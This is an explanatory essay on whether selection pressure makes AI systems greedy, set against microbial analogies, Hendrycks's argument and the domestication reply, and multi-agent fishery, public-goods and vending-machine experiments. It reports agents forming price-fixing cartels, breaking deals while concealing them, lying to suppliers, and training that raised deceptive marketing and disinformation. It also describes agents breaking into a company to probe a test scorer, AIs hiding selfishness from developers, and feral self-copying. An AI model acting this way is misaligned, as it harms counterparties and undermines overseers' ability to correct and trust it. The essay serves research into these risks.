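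In a shared flask, the fast strain uses up the glucose before the efficient one can benefit from its efficiency. In *Availability of public goods shapes the evolution of competing metabolic strategies*, Bachmann, Fischlechner and colleagues (2013) instead grew the cells in tiny droplets of liquid suspended in oil. Each droplet started with one cell, so any glucose its descendants didn't waste was available to them later. The researchers then mixed the contents of all the droplets and started again with new ones. The slow, efficient strain became more common with each transfer.

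The two strains and the sugar were the same in both conditions, and neither strain had become more generous. A later review, *Public goods and metabolic strategies* (Bachmann, Bruggeman and colleagues, 2016), describes the difference as one between public and private goods. A thrifty strain loses when competitors can eat the sugar it saves, and wins when they can't.

Growing bacteria in droplets doesn't reliably select for efficiency, though. Rabbers, Gottstein and colleagues (2021) tried the method on a different bacterium in *Selection for Cell Yield Does Not Reduce Overflow Metabolism in Escherichia coli*, and it still excreted as much half-used food as acetate. Only the number of cells it made while later consuming that acetate changed. The experiment selected for a high cell count, and using food efficiently is only one way to achieve that. The 2016 review had pointed out that bacteria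 can also raise their numbers by making smaller cells.

Fast growth doesn't always involve waste, either. *“Ant” and “Grasshopper” Life-History Strategies in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* found a clear trade-off between speed and efficiency in yeast when glucose was limited, but not when a rich medium was included. An AI that gathers processors faster than its rivals might also use them more efficiently, in which case putting each AI in its own "droplet" wouldn't favour the modest one.

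Other cases fall between the flask and the droplet. In *Resource competition and social conflict in experimental populations of yeast*, MacLean and Gudelj ran competitions between "cheater" and "cooperator" strains that processed glucose differently. Sometimes one strain drove out the other and sometimes they coexisted, depending on how the environment varied in space and time. *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens* reports that T4, a virus that infects bacteria, evolved to be less infectious when it could move only between neighbouring populations of its host. When it could move anywhere, "rapacious" variants took over, killing their hosts so quickly that they produced fewer viruses in total.

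*Social Bacteriophages* explains such results by selection at two levels. Rapacious viruses multiply faster than prudent ones within a colony, but colonies of mostly prudent viruses grow faster than the others. Suppose, as an invented example, that colony A has 90 prudent viruses and 10 rapacious ones, while colony B has 10 prudent and 90 rapacious. In A, prudent viruses triple and rapacious ones multiply by 3.5. In B, where the hosts soon die, the number of prudent viruses stays the same and rapacious ones multiply by 1.5. The rapacious share rises in both colonies, from 10% to 11.5% in A and from 90% to 93% in B. But the two colonies together now have 280 prudent viruses and 170 rapacious ones, so the prudent share of the total has risen from 50% to 62%.

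This advantage lasts only if the viruses keep forming colonies mainly with their own kind. If they all mix, they in effect form one colony, and the rapacious viruses win. Software can move between computers almost instantly, so AIs would mix freely unless somebody stopped them. A fixed allotment of processors that no other AI can use would work like a droplet. AIs that bid against each other in one market for processors would be like viruses mixed in the flask.

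### Hendrycks's argument

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will probably make the most influential AIs selfish. His argument has five premises:

1. There will be many AIs, and they will differ. Companies, armies and individuals have different needs, so they will adapt their systems to different tasks and give them stricter or looser limits.
2. New AIs will resemble old ones, because developers modify successful systems, imitate them and reuse their training data. Exact copying isn't necessary.
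3. Some designs will spread more than others. Being useful helps a design spread, but so does merely seeming useful, being awkward to switch off, or having influence and resources.
4. Competition will make this selection powerful. An organisation that checks every decision its AI makes will lose to one that doesn't, so people will hand over more and more control. AIs can also go through many generations in the time humans take for one.
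5. Selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, by which he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own kind at the expense of others. The agent need not intend this, any more than a cuckoo intends to harm the birds that raise its chicks.

To illustrate the last two, Hendrycks compares an AI that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. The second can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when it won't be caught. It will usually perform at least as well, so a company under pressure has a reason to prefer it.

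Selection has also produced a lot of cooperation, including sterile worker ants and vampire bats that share blood with hungry companions. Hendrycks reviews the usual explanations for this cooperation and argues that the mechanisms they describe won't help humans much.

One is *reciprocity*, in which an animal helps another that will probably return the favour. This works only if the returned favour is worth having. Humans can offer a lot to AIs of roughly human ability, but perhaps very little to a superintelligence. A good reputation among humans would lose its value for the same reason. AIs might still benefit from cooperating with each other.

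Kinship can also explain altruism. A gene for helping relatives can spread if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely the two are related, is greater than the loss to the helper. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a sacrifice of 1 is worthwhile if the sibling gains more than 2. Copies of the same AI have a relatedness of 1 in this sense, while an AI and a human have a relatedness of about zero. Hendrycks notes that we are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we don't treat cows well. Kin selection could produce large families of AIs that are very generous to each other and work together to take resources from everyone else.

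Competition between groups favours cooperation within them, as it did for the prudent viruses. But this benefits humans only if groups that include humans do better than groups that don't, and Hendrycks expects that AIs will eventually do better on their own. He adds that chimpanzees cooperate within their troop but are vicious to outsiders.

His remaining candidate is moral reasoning, which he argues would protect us only if there are moral truths that reason can discover, if acting on them is good for humans, and if AIs that know them also follow them. He thinks any of these might be true, but that we shouldn't stake our future on all three being true.

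The argument about cooperation is persuasive when applied to AIs that no longer need people, but much less so for the period before that, when people still own the data centres, pay the electricity bills and decide which AIs to run. Premise four is supposed to show how the earlier period leads to the later one, and his critics think the argument goes wrong at this step.

### Breeding tame machines

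In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich grant that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds have become meeker and more obedient, because people don't breed from dogs that bite and often have them killed.

They argue that Hendrycks starts with a broad definition of natural selection, which includes breeding, but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. Selfishness evolves so often in the wild because nobody chooses which organisms reproduce. When somebody does, the traits that evolve depend on what that person wants. They define a population as domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and today's AIs meet that definition. GPT-5 exists because GPT-4's developers decided to build a successor and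 chose what it should be like, not because GPT-4 outcompeted other models and reproduced.

Boudry and Friederich describe other ways in which AI development differs from typical natural selection. Wild animals inherit mainly from their parents, whereas AI companies borrow ideas from their rivals. Evolution mostly proceeds by small changes, while engineers can discard a design and start again. These differences weaken the analogy with animals, but they are less reassuring about greed. If a company can copy a rival's profitable but greedy AI within a month, greed spreads faster than it would by inheritance alone.

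Unlike animals in the wild, AI systems have developers who are trying to breed out greed. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, tells them not to adopt aims of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or accumulating computing power, data or credentials. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 asks them not to seek or keep power in unauthorised ways, and to be willing to refuse power they shouldn't have.

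Written rules affect selection only when a developer retrains or discards a model that breaks them. The same developer also favours models that can finish long and difficult tasks, which often requires getting access to accounts, tools and extra processors, so the two pressures can conflict. The rules also let users decide how big the task is. An AI told to make an investment fund as large as possible can gather a great deal without developing any aims of its own.

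A more serious difficulty is that an AI may know what its developers are selecting for and hide its selfishness. A dog doesn't know that biting will keep it from being bred, so it can't strategically hold back. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so the argument may be circular. For this to count as natural selection, they say, hidden selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the developers noticing and responding, and nobody has given a compelling reason to expect that.

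The charge of circularity seems only partly right. Selection explains why a greedy variant spreads, not where the first one comes from, and the earlier calculation assumed that 1% of the population was already greedy. Hendrycks can also point to Boehm's observation that thousands of generations of punishment haven't eliminated the human tendency to bully, because many potential bullies behave well whenever they would get caught. But Boudry and Friederich are right that the greedy variant needs time to spread, so developers who notice it after ten generations can still remove it, though they may not be able to after a thousand.

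### When someone else does the choosing

Boudry and Friederich admit that domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since people have also bred dogs to fight. How reassuring their reply is therefore depends on who selects the AI systems.

Competition for customers has made some dangerous technologies much safer. Boudry and Friederich's best example is aviation, where airlines with bad safety records lose passengers. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They also argue that nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

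But airline passengers want the plane to be safe because they are on it, whereas the buyer of a greedy AI may be the one person who benefits from its greed. A company choosing between two purchasing agents will probably prefer the one that gets more processors for its money, even if rivals go short. In this respect the agent is like a fishing boat, whose owner gets all of the profit from a large catch but suffers only a small part of the damage to the fishery.

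*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes the optimistic view that AIs become the opposite of selfish because people select them for usefulness. It argues that the real danger is flattery, since an AI that always agrees with its users may confirm their delusions. It is plausible that AIs would be unselfish towards their own users, but an agent can be slavishly devoted to one person and greedy towards everyone else. If users want more than their share, that devotion would lead their agents to take it.

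Food production may offer a precedent for selection that favours greed. Yeast gets about 32 molecules of ATP from a molecule of glucose if it uses oxygen and only 2 if it ferments, yet it ferments when sugar is plentiful, even with oxygen available. *Food environments select microorganisms based on selfish energetic behavior* suggests that human food-making has favoured microbes that use sugar fast and wastefully. The idea is speculative, and yeast fermented like this long before anyone brewed beer. Still, brewers had no reason to breed thriftier yeast, since the alcohol they want is the yeast's waste. If the idea is right, these microbes are both domesticated and greedy, because their greed was useful to the people who kept them.

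A penalty could counteract buyers' preferences, but it would have to increase with the rewards of greed. If greedy agents earned their owners so much that their numbers grew by 10% per period, while the number of modest ones grew by 2%, a regulator would have to remove more than 7% of the greedy agents each period to stop their share from growing.

*Militaries.* An army, like a dog breeder, has strong reasons to want obedience, but it also wants weapons that win. Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs bred for lethality would be dangerous despite being domesticated in their sense of the word. They cite an extreme case imagined by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army fences off a robot factory and lets millions of robots fight for control of it. The winners reproduce, and the robots become steadily deadlier.

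Selection could escape an army's control without the army going that far. In peacetime, officers choose weapons by testing them. In a long war, enemy attacks also affect which designs spread, because engineers study and copy the systems that survive. Systems that protect their own supplies, seize the other side's and keep working when they lose contact with headquarters would tend to survive. The engineers might dislike some of these traits but keep them because removing them would make the systems too likely to be destroyed.

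*The AIs themselves.* AI systems already help to design their successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), which tries to adapt the mathematics of evolution to such systems, stresses that humans will at least initially decide which systems get computing power, and hence which lineages grow. This is roughly domestication, and it lasts only as long as humans really make the decision. If a committee always follows an AI's advice about allocating computing power, it has given up control, even if no AI has escaped.

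Boudry and Friederich argue that even then selection would not be blind. A superintelligence that designed its own successors would do so with more foresight than human breeders, and they ask why it would submit to a bumbling process like natural selection. This is a good question about a singleton, but if there are several lineages, each may plan its own future brilliantly and still have no control over the others. Foresight removes random variation from evolution, but lineages can still grow at different rates. If one lineage designs its successors to cure diseases and another designs them to multiply, the second will become more common unless something holds it back, even though neither is acting blindly.

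An AI could also copy itself from computer to computer without anyone's permission. Boudry and Friederich call this *going feral*, as when a domestic animal escapes and chooses its own mates, and they agree with Hendrycks that it is dangerous. In a later essay for Human Progress, Boudry writes that anything that survives millions of rounds of such selection will behave like a hardy weed, and that we should probably ban self-replicating AIs. This is a large concession, because a few feral AIs would be enough to start a population, and it would grow faster than the population of domestic AIs, whose owners limit their copying.

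### Could selection favour a wider self?

*Make Superintelligence Loving* accepts that superintelligences will evolve to be self-interested, but argues that selection over very long periods might still favour kindness. An AI's hardware, software and tasks can all change over the centuries, and only its striving to survive must stay the same. An AI that endures might therefore come to think of that striving as its real self. Since other living things strive too, it would begin to see itself in them.

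According to the essay, this attitude would also be useful. When an asteroid wiped out the dinosaurs, smaller animals survived and life continued. Similarly, if a catastrophe destroyed all digital minds, an AI that identified with all life would be glad that something else was left. The essay admits that ruthless AIs might win in the short run. It recommends encouraging early systems to think in centuries, in the hope that they will skip the greedy stage.

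The asteroid example seems to count against the essay's argument. The survival of small mammals did not help the dinosaurs, and a dinosaur that had protected mammals would have left no more descendants than one that ate them. An AI with a wider idea of self might find comfort in the survival of other life, but that comfort would not help it make more copies of itself. Selection also depends on how fast rivals reproduce now, not on what would be best in a million years. If the loving AIs grow one percentage point more slowly than the ruthless ones, they may be a tiny minority long before the asteroid arrives.

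Readers of the essay also objected that an AI that loves all life might not favour humans. If it counts individuals, it might prefer insects. One reader thought the AI need only let existing minds go on living as they choose, which might take only a token share of its resources. It isn't obvious why selection would favour an AI that gave up even that share.

A more promising version makes humans useful to the AI's own survival. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI lineages in which behaviour that benefits humans slows immediate reproduction but can strengthen people's ability to support the lineage. The AIs need not care about human welfare or decide to cooperate. In a risky environment, selection can favour lineages that mix helpful and self-directed behaviour, because they grow faster in the long run than lineages with only one or the other.

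A hypothetical example shows how a lineage of AIs that both looks after itself and helps humans can outgrow lineages that do only one. Suppose that calm and disastrous periods alternate. A lineage that looks after only itself doubles in each calm period but shrinks to 40% of its size in each disaster, so it shrinks to 80% over each pair of periods. A lineage that puts everything into helping humans never grows, but grateful humans rebuild whatever it loses, so it stays the same size. A third lineage divides its efforts equally and gets the average of the two results, multiplying by 1.5 in calm periods and by 0.7 in disasters, so it grows by 5% over each pair. The selfish lineage gradually disappears, even though it grows fastest in every calm period.

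This is a reason for selection to favour some restraint towards humans, even without wisdom or love, but only if the help reaches the right recipients and the AIs continue to need us. In the model, selection favours no helpful behaviour if targeting is too inaccurate, even when AI lineages can't restore themselves after a disaster. In the made-up example, a selfish lineage that learned to repair itself would keep 60% of its size in a disaster instead of 40%. It would then grow by 20% over each pair of periods and overtake the helpful lineages.

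## What do AI agents do when they share or compete for resources?

Nobody has observed greedy AIs reproducing more than modest ones, but researchers have put groups of AI agents into simulated orchards, fisheries and markets to see how much they take. The researchers nearly always choose the agents' goal, so the results can't show whether an AI would start wanting resources on its own. The results are better evidence of how AIs compete, because the agents usually have to decide whether to leave resources that another agent could take.

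### The armed apple picker

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained simulated apple pickers by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns to repeat those that bring reward. The pickers received a reward for each apple. Apples grew back faster near other apples, and a patch stripped of all its apples stayed bare until the next game. A picker could also fire a beam that removed another picker from the game for 25 steps.

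A picker on its own learned to harvest sustainably, but groups did so only after a period of overharvesting. For roughly the first 900 games, they were too clumsy to do much damage. Then they became efficient enough to strip the orchard about halfway through each game, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. After about 1,500 games, the harvest began to recover because the pickers had learned to shoot each other. With some of them always out of the game, the rest could pick freely without exhausting the trees.

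In another version, only one of twelve pickers had the beam. That picker drove the others out of a territory, harvested it sustainably and collected more apples than they did. Like the thrifty bacteria in their droplets, it could save food without losing it to others.

### One month at the lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models' ability to talk to each other and their knowledge of overfishing help them avoid depleting a shared resource. In their simulation, GovSim, five copies of the same model share a fishery, a pasture or a river. The lake in the fishery holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, learn what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for good. A full run lasts twelve months.

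Suppose the lake is full and four agents catch 10 tons each. If the fifth does the same, 50 tons remain and double to 100. If it catches 30 tons instead, only 30 remain, and the next month starts with 60. The five can then catch only 30 tons between them, or 6 each, without shrinking the stock further. The table shows the totals for the year if the agents keep the stock steady from the second month on and share the catch equally.

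| First-month catches | Stock in month two | Fifth agent's total | Total for each of the others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All take 10 tons | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Fifth takes 30, others take 10 | 60 | 96 | 76 |
| All take 20 tons | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The greedy agent beats its neighbours by 20 tons but ends up 24 tons worse off than if it had held back. Greed can still make sense for an agent that distrusts the others, since it gains little by leaving fish that it expects them to catch.

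Several of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested, including Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Haiku, used up the resource in the first month of every run and averaged exactly 20 units each. The best model, GPT-4o, kept it from running out for the full year in 53.3% of runs across the three scenarios. Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7% of runs and the original GPT-4 in 6.7%.

Much of the failure seems to come from poor foresight rather than greed. When the models chose a catch without a group discussion, they picked a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. The researchers then told each agent how large a catch would shrink the stock if everyone took that much. This prompt, a version of the moral question "What if everybody does that?", made the resource last four months longer on average. Removing the monthly discussion increased overuse by about 22%.

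A truly greedy agent was harder to manage. Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer to a community of four GPT-4o agents and told it to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The share of runs that lasted the year fell to 33.3%, and the average catch fell from 66.0 units to 34.8. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a very large catch at first, but the others persuaded it to take less, much as Boehm's foragers would have.

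### Newer models write their own laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) put eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, into a harsher version of the fishery. Each agent needed seven units of fish per round, and any agent that couldn't cover a shortfall from its savings left the game permanently. Each model played five runs in each condition, for a total of 40 runs per condition.

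When the lake could supply 50 units per round and the agents needed only 35, at least one agent survived all twelve rounds in 72.5% of runs, and no agent starved in 52.5%. These figures look better than those from 2024, but the rules differ and the 2024 models also did best in the fishery, so it is hard to say how much the models have improved.

Rehm then let the agents write laws as short computer programs, test them and vote on them. The agents could limit catches, fine each other, redistribute savings or exile a member. With these powers, the share of runs without starvation rose to 75%. If the laws had no effect, a difference this large would arise about 3.5% of the time, or 21% after correcting for the study's six comparisons, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

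The laws barely helped when a lake shrank until it could feed only four of the five agents. One run in 40 avoided starvation with laws, and none did without them. The agents often proposed exiling someone but seldom passed the proposal. To find out why, Rehm replayed a vote on one such law. The law passed 8.3% of the time when the ballot named an agent to be removed immediately, and 54.7% of the time when the ballot named nobody and the removal would happen later.

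A shared reserve worked much better. When the community began with 100 units in its treasury, 11 of the 40 runs avoided starvation, and in 10 of those all five agents survived. The agents also almost stopped proposing exile once there was something to redistribute, so their willingness to remove each other seems to have come mainly from need.

### Does more reasoning make agents greedier?

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) found that models often became less generous when they had more time to think. One of their tests was a single-round public goods game, a simpler version of the one Fehr and Gächter's students played. Four players each choose whether to contribute their points to a project, which doubles the contributions and divides the total equally among them. As in the students' game, a free rider earns more than a contributor.

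GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 when it first worked through fifteen reasoning steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer cut cooperation by 57.7%. The study then compared models from four companies with their reasoning counterparts, which produce a long chain of thought before answering.

| Models | Contributions without reasoning | Contributions with reasoning |
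| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI GPT-4o and o1 | 96 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 23 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 99 of 100 | 93 of 100 |

In a single round, a player who cares only about its own total does best by keeping its points. This strategy works less well over many rounds. When groups of four played ten rounds, all-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, while all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, and the partners gradually stopped contributing. With two of each model, the overall cooperation rate began at 57.5% and ended below 50%.

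Reasoning also made o1 less willing to punish. It paid to punish someone who had mistreated a third party in 59 of 100 trials, compared with 98 for GPT-4o. This fits the worry that an AI that calculates its own benefits would leave many offences unpunished. But DeepSeek's and Claude's reasoning models punished more than their non-reasoning counterparts in the same game, so reasoning does not always reduce punishment.

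By 2026, neither kind of model cooperated in some tests, so the difference between them had disappeared. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models on four one-off dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Large and small models defected throughout, with or without reasoning.

Yet Rehm found that reasoning helped in the lake that could not feed everyone. Extended reasoning raised the share of runs without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5% and cut a measure of overfishing from 57.7% to 35%. The agents proposed more remedies and passed more of them. However, all eleven successful runs involved removing members from the group, so the improvement was not due to kindness.

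Reasoning therefore seems to make agents better at following the incentives they can see. In a one-off public goods game, the incentive is to keep everything, while in a fishery, an agent that looks far enough ahead can see that an empty lake will ruin it too. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of AI agents that overuse a shared energy supply, reviews experiments in which capable models fail to coordinate even when they would lose nothing by coordinating. So reasoning ability does not guarantee that agents will find the better outcome.

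### A fair share, whatever the stakes

Models can also look cooperative without responding much to incentives. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 games with five models. In each game, six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. Players keep what they have left if the pool reaches 120 units; otherwise, a catastrophe destroys it all with probability p.

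If every player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player expects to keep 40(1 − p) units. When p is 0.9, that is 4 units, so the group does much better if everyone contributes. When p is 0.1, it is 36 units, so the target is not worth reaching. The two options are equally good at p = 0.5.

Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed roughly 20 units at every positive level of risk. All but GPT-5.6 Luna also did so at zero risk, when there was no loss to prevent. Grok 4.20 contributed about 37 units at zero risk. In the original human experiment with these rules, groups reached the target in half the games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%.

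Not knowing which strategy earns more on average doesn't fully explain this. When Huynh and colleagues asked about that separately, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but they still contributed almost the same amounts. A very cautious player might pay 20 units to avoid even a small chance of losing everything, but caution can't explain paying when there is no risk.

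The habit of paying one's share was easy to switch off where paying was useless, which makes it less reassuring in an AI than it might seem. When the prompt said that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution at zero risk fell from 20.9 units to 0.3. The models in *CoopEval* also had selfish goals, which may partly explain why they defected while the models here paid, though the games also differ.

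The habit also often failed when different models played together. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. Groups of only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. A small shortfall from one player was enough to make the group fail, because the others had contributed nothing extra to cover it.

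### Contracts, and who is outside them

If agents follow incentives, we could try to change the incentives. *CoopEval* tested four ways to do so. Agents played repeatedly with the same partner, saw the past behaviour of new partners, handed their decisions to a trusted mediator, or signed contracts that imposed payments for particular actions. Contracts and mediators worked best. Repetition worked much less well when partners kept changing.

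A contract can make cooperation the better choice for both players in a prisoner's dilemma. In the paper's version, both players get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Now suppose they sign a contract that says anyone who defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 2 points. The defector then gets 1 and the cooperator gets 2, so each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does. Neither has to be generous, but both need to be sure that someone will enforce the contract.

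The researchers also simulated selection by making higher-earning models more common. Under these arrangements, selection increased cooperation. This supports part of the reply to Hendrycks, since competition need not favour selfish behaviour if the rules make selfishness unprofitable, though someone still has to supply rules that the agents can't evade.

Communication helped GovSim's agents save their fish, but agents can also use it to cooperate with each other while being greedy towards everyone else. *Emergent Price-Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a post on an online forum, describes auctions in which three AI buyers and three AI sellers traded for eight rounds and could message each other. All the models tested used the messages to form cartels and agree on minimum prices, which helped them take more from the other side of the market.

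### Rival vending machines

Andon Labs, an AI testing company, runs a longer market simulation called Vending-Bench. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent manages a vending machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, and its headline score is the average of five runs. The goal is to make as much money as possible, so it is insatiable by design. In the Arena version, several agents run competing machines at the same location.

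Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average when it ran a business alone, and formed a price-fixing cartel when it competed in the Arena. Its successors did not simply become greedier as they became more capable. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less often than earlier models, and also performed worse. The older tactics returned with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how the model planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate his prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

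In the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on a simulated San Francisco street. They could email each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three paid $1.50 per bottle. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted on Reece's blog (2026).

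A made-up example shows why one cent could matter. Suppose 90 customers a day always buy from the cheapest machine, and split evenly if prices are the same. If all three machines charge $2.15, each makes a daily profit of $19.50. If Sol alone charges $2.14, it sells all 90 bottles and makes $57.60, while the others make nothing. Sol's gain lasts only until the others match its price, after which each makes $19.20, slightly less than before.

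Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site that also draws on TechCrunch. Opus 5 cancelled a deal with Kimi K3 and didn't mention it for a week, during which Kimi K3 faced lower prices from both competitors. Opus 5 also started selling wholesale without being told to, and offered rivals discounts if they followed its retail prices.

Agents can apparently also win without behaving badly, if they are good enough at the rest of the business. *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said his company's GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics, while Opus lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Altman had an obvious interest in the comparison, but he was citing Andon Labs' results.

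### What happens when winners multiply

In these markets, models compete but don't learn from the results. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) went further and trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, and on social media, a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The models behaved this way even when they were instructed to stay truthful.

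This is close to what Hendrycks feared, because the dishonesty was a by-product of selecting for success. The last figure may partly reflect a low starting point, since a rare behaviour can nearly triple and still be rare. The agents were also competing for influence over an audience rather than a stock that could run out, so the experiment is better evidence of how far competing agents will go to gain an advantage than of whether they will hoard.

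In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes followed populations of agents over several generations. They gave each agent 10 units and paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair could give some of its units to the other, which received twice that amount. If a donor gave 4 units, it kept 6 and its partner rose to 18, so the pair's total increased from 20 to 24. The better-performing half of the agents survived to the next generation, and new agents learned from the survivors' strategies.

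The outcome depended on the model. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned more on average than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than groups of GPT-4o. Selection might have been expected to wipe out generosity in all of them, because an agent that gave nothing kept its lead over its current partner. An option to spend resources on punishing others helped the Claude groups earn still more but didn't help the other two, so punishment doesn't always work among AIs, just as it doesn't always work among humans.

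Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from their games to calculate which models would spread if agents tended to copy those that earned more. Within a group of six, whoever contributes least earns most, since everyone faces the same chance of catastrophe. When the population was a single group, selection therefore favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that often skipped the last payment. With a catastrophe risk of 90%, the selected groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if the model had been chosen at random.

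The result changed once agents from different groups could be compared. In a population of 30 that mixed at random into groups of six, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed exactly its fair share, when the risk was moderate or high. An agent that caused its own group to fail still did better than its partners, but often worse than agents in groups that had succeeded. A population of only seven or eight agents was enough to change the result. At low risk, selection favoured Qwen3-235B whether agents were compared within one group or across groups.

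In two other studies that Huynh and colleagues cite, the outcome depended on who was competing and on group size. In one, prompts evolved to produce defection when individuals competed, but stayed cooperative when groups competed, as the prudent viruses did. In the other, imitation of high earners drove larger *groups* to selfish outcomes. This doesn't contradict the result for larger *populations*, because that calculation always used groups of six.

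### Goals, prompts and short games

The agents in most of these studies pursued goals they were given. For example, an agent that tries to make as much money as possible in Vending-Bench is following its instructions, although nobody told it to mislead its rivals.

Agents can also use means that nobody authorised. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked rather than to steal answer keys.

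The wording of a prompt can affect a model's behaviour more than the situation does. In Rehm's fishery, when food was too scarce for everyone, models voted for their own removal 91% of the time if the prompt included a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time if it included one about self-interest. Here, as with the contemplative prompts, behaviour that changes this easily is weak evidence of a model's goals.

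Most of the games are also short. GovSim lasts twelve months and the public goods games ten rounds, so an agent can't build up a lead over decades, copy itself or buy the shared resource. Some models behave differently in a final round, which a real economy doesn't have. Models may also recognise a famous dilemma from their training data, which is why Li and Shirado didn't tell theirs that the game would repeat. TechFeed reports that Petersson of Andon Labs thinks it is also unsafe to assume that models behave badly only because they know a simulation isn't real. Nobody has established that models can reliably tell a simulation from reality.

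A superintelligence would probably not empty a lake by miscalculating how fast fish breed. Such mistakes are one cause of overuse in these experiments, and perhaps the main one in GovSim. Avoiding them would not remove the temptation to undercut a rival or break a promise at the right moment, and a superintelligence would be much better at both. These games also tend to give every agent the same powers. The picker with the only beam is a closer model of a superintelligence among weaker agents, and it protected its trees by keeping the other eleven pickers away.

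## Would competition among superintelligences wear restraint away?

Several superintelligences of similar strength might each be content with a small part of the universe and still end up taking as much of it as they could. A rival can use any resources that one leaves alone, and a superintelligence that uses its own resources for anything but growth falls slightly further behind. Pessimists expect this pressure to eventually remove every kind of restraint. Optimists reply that restraint is a smaller handicap than it looks, or that competition makes agents more cooperative.

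### Work without play

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, warns against trusting evolution to go on producing good things because it has so far produced minds, language and science. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, we would find ourselves on one of the others, with a long history of success behind us. He then describes two futures in which intelligence and complexity keep increasing while everything we value disappears.

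One of Bostrom's scenarios begins with *uploads*, working copies of human brains that run on computers. Engineers learn to separate an upload's abilities into modules. An upload can then rent an arithmetic module instead of knowing arithmetic, and hire other modules to speak for it and even run its personal life. Some uploads prefer to do these things themselves, but they are less efficient and gradually lose out. The economy could end up as a vast trade among modules, none of them conscious, so it would be extremely rich but nobody would enjoy the wealth. Bostrom allows that modules might work well only in bundles that resemble a human mind, but he sees no compelling reason to count on it.

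In the other future, the workers are still conscious but no longer do anything for its own sake. Humans joke, dance and fall in love partly because these habits helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. If endless drudgery were more productive, workers who spent every moment making tiny improvements in output would replace those who took time off. An AI that leaves a star unused because it values wild stars is also giving up output for something it cares about, so competition could eliminate its restraint in the same way.

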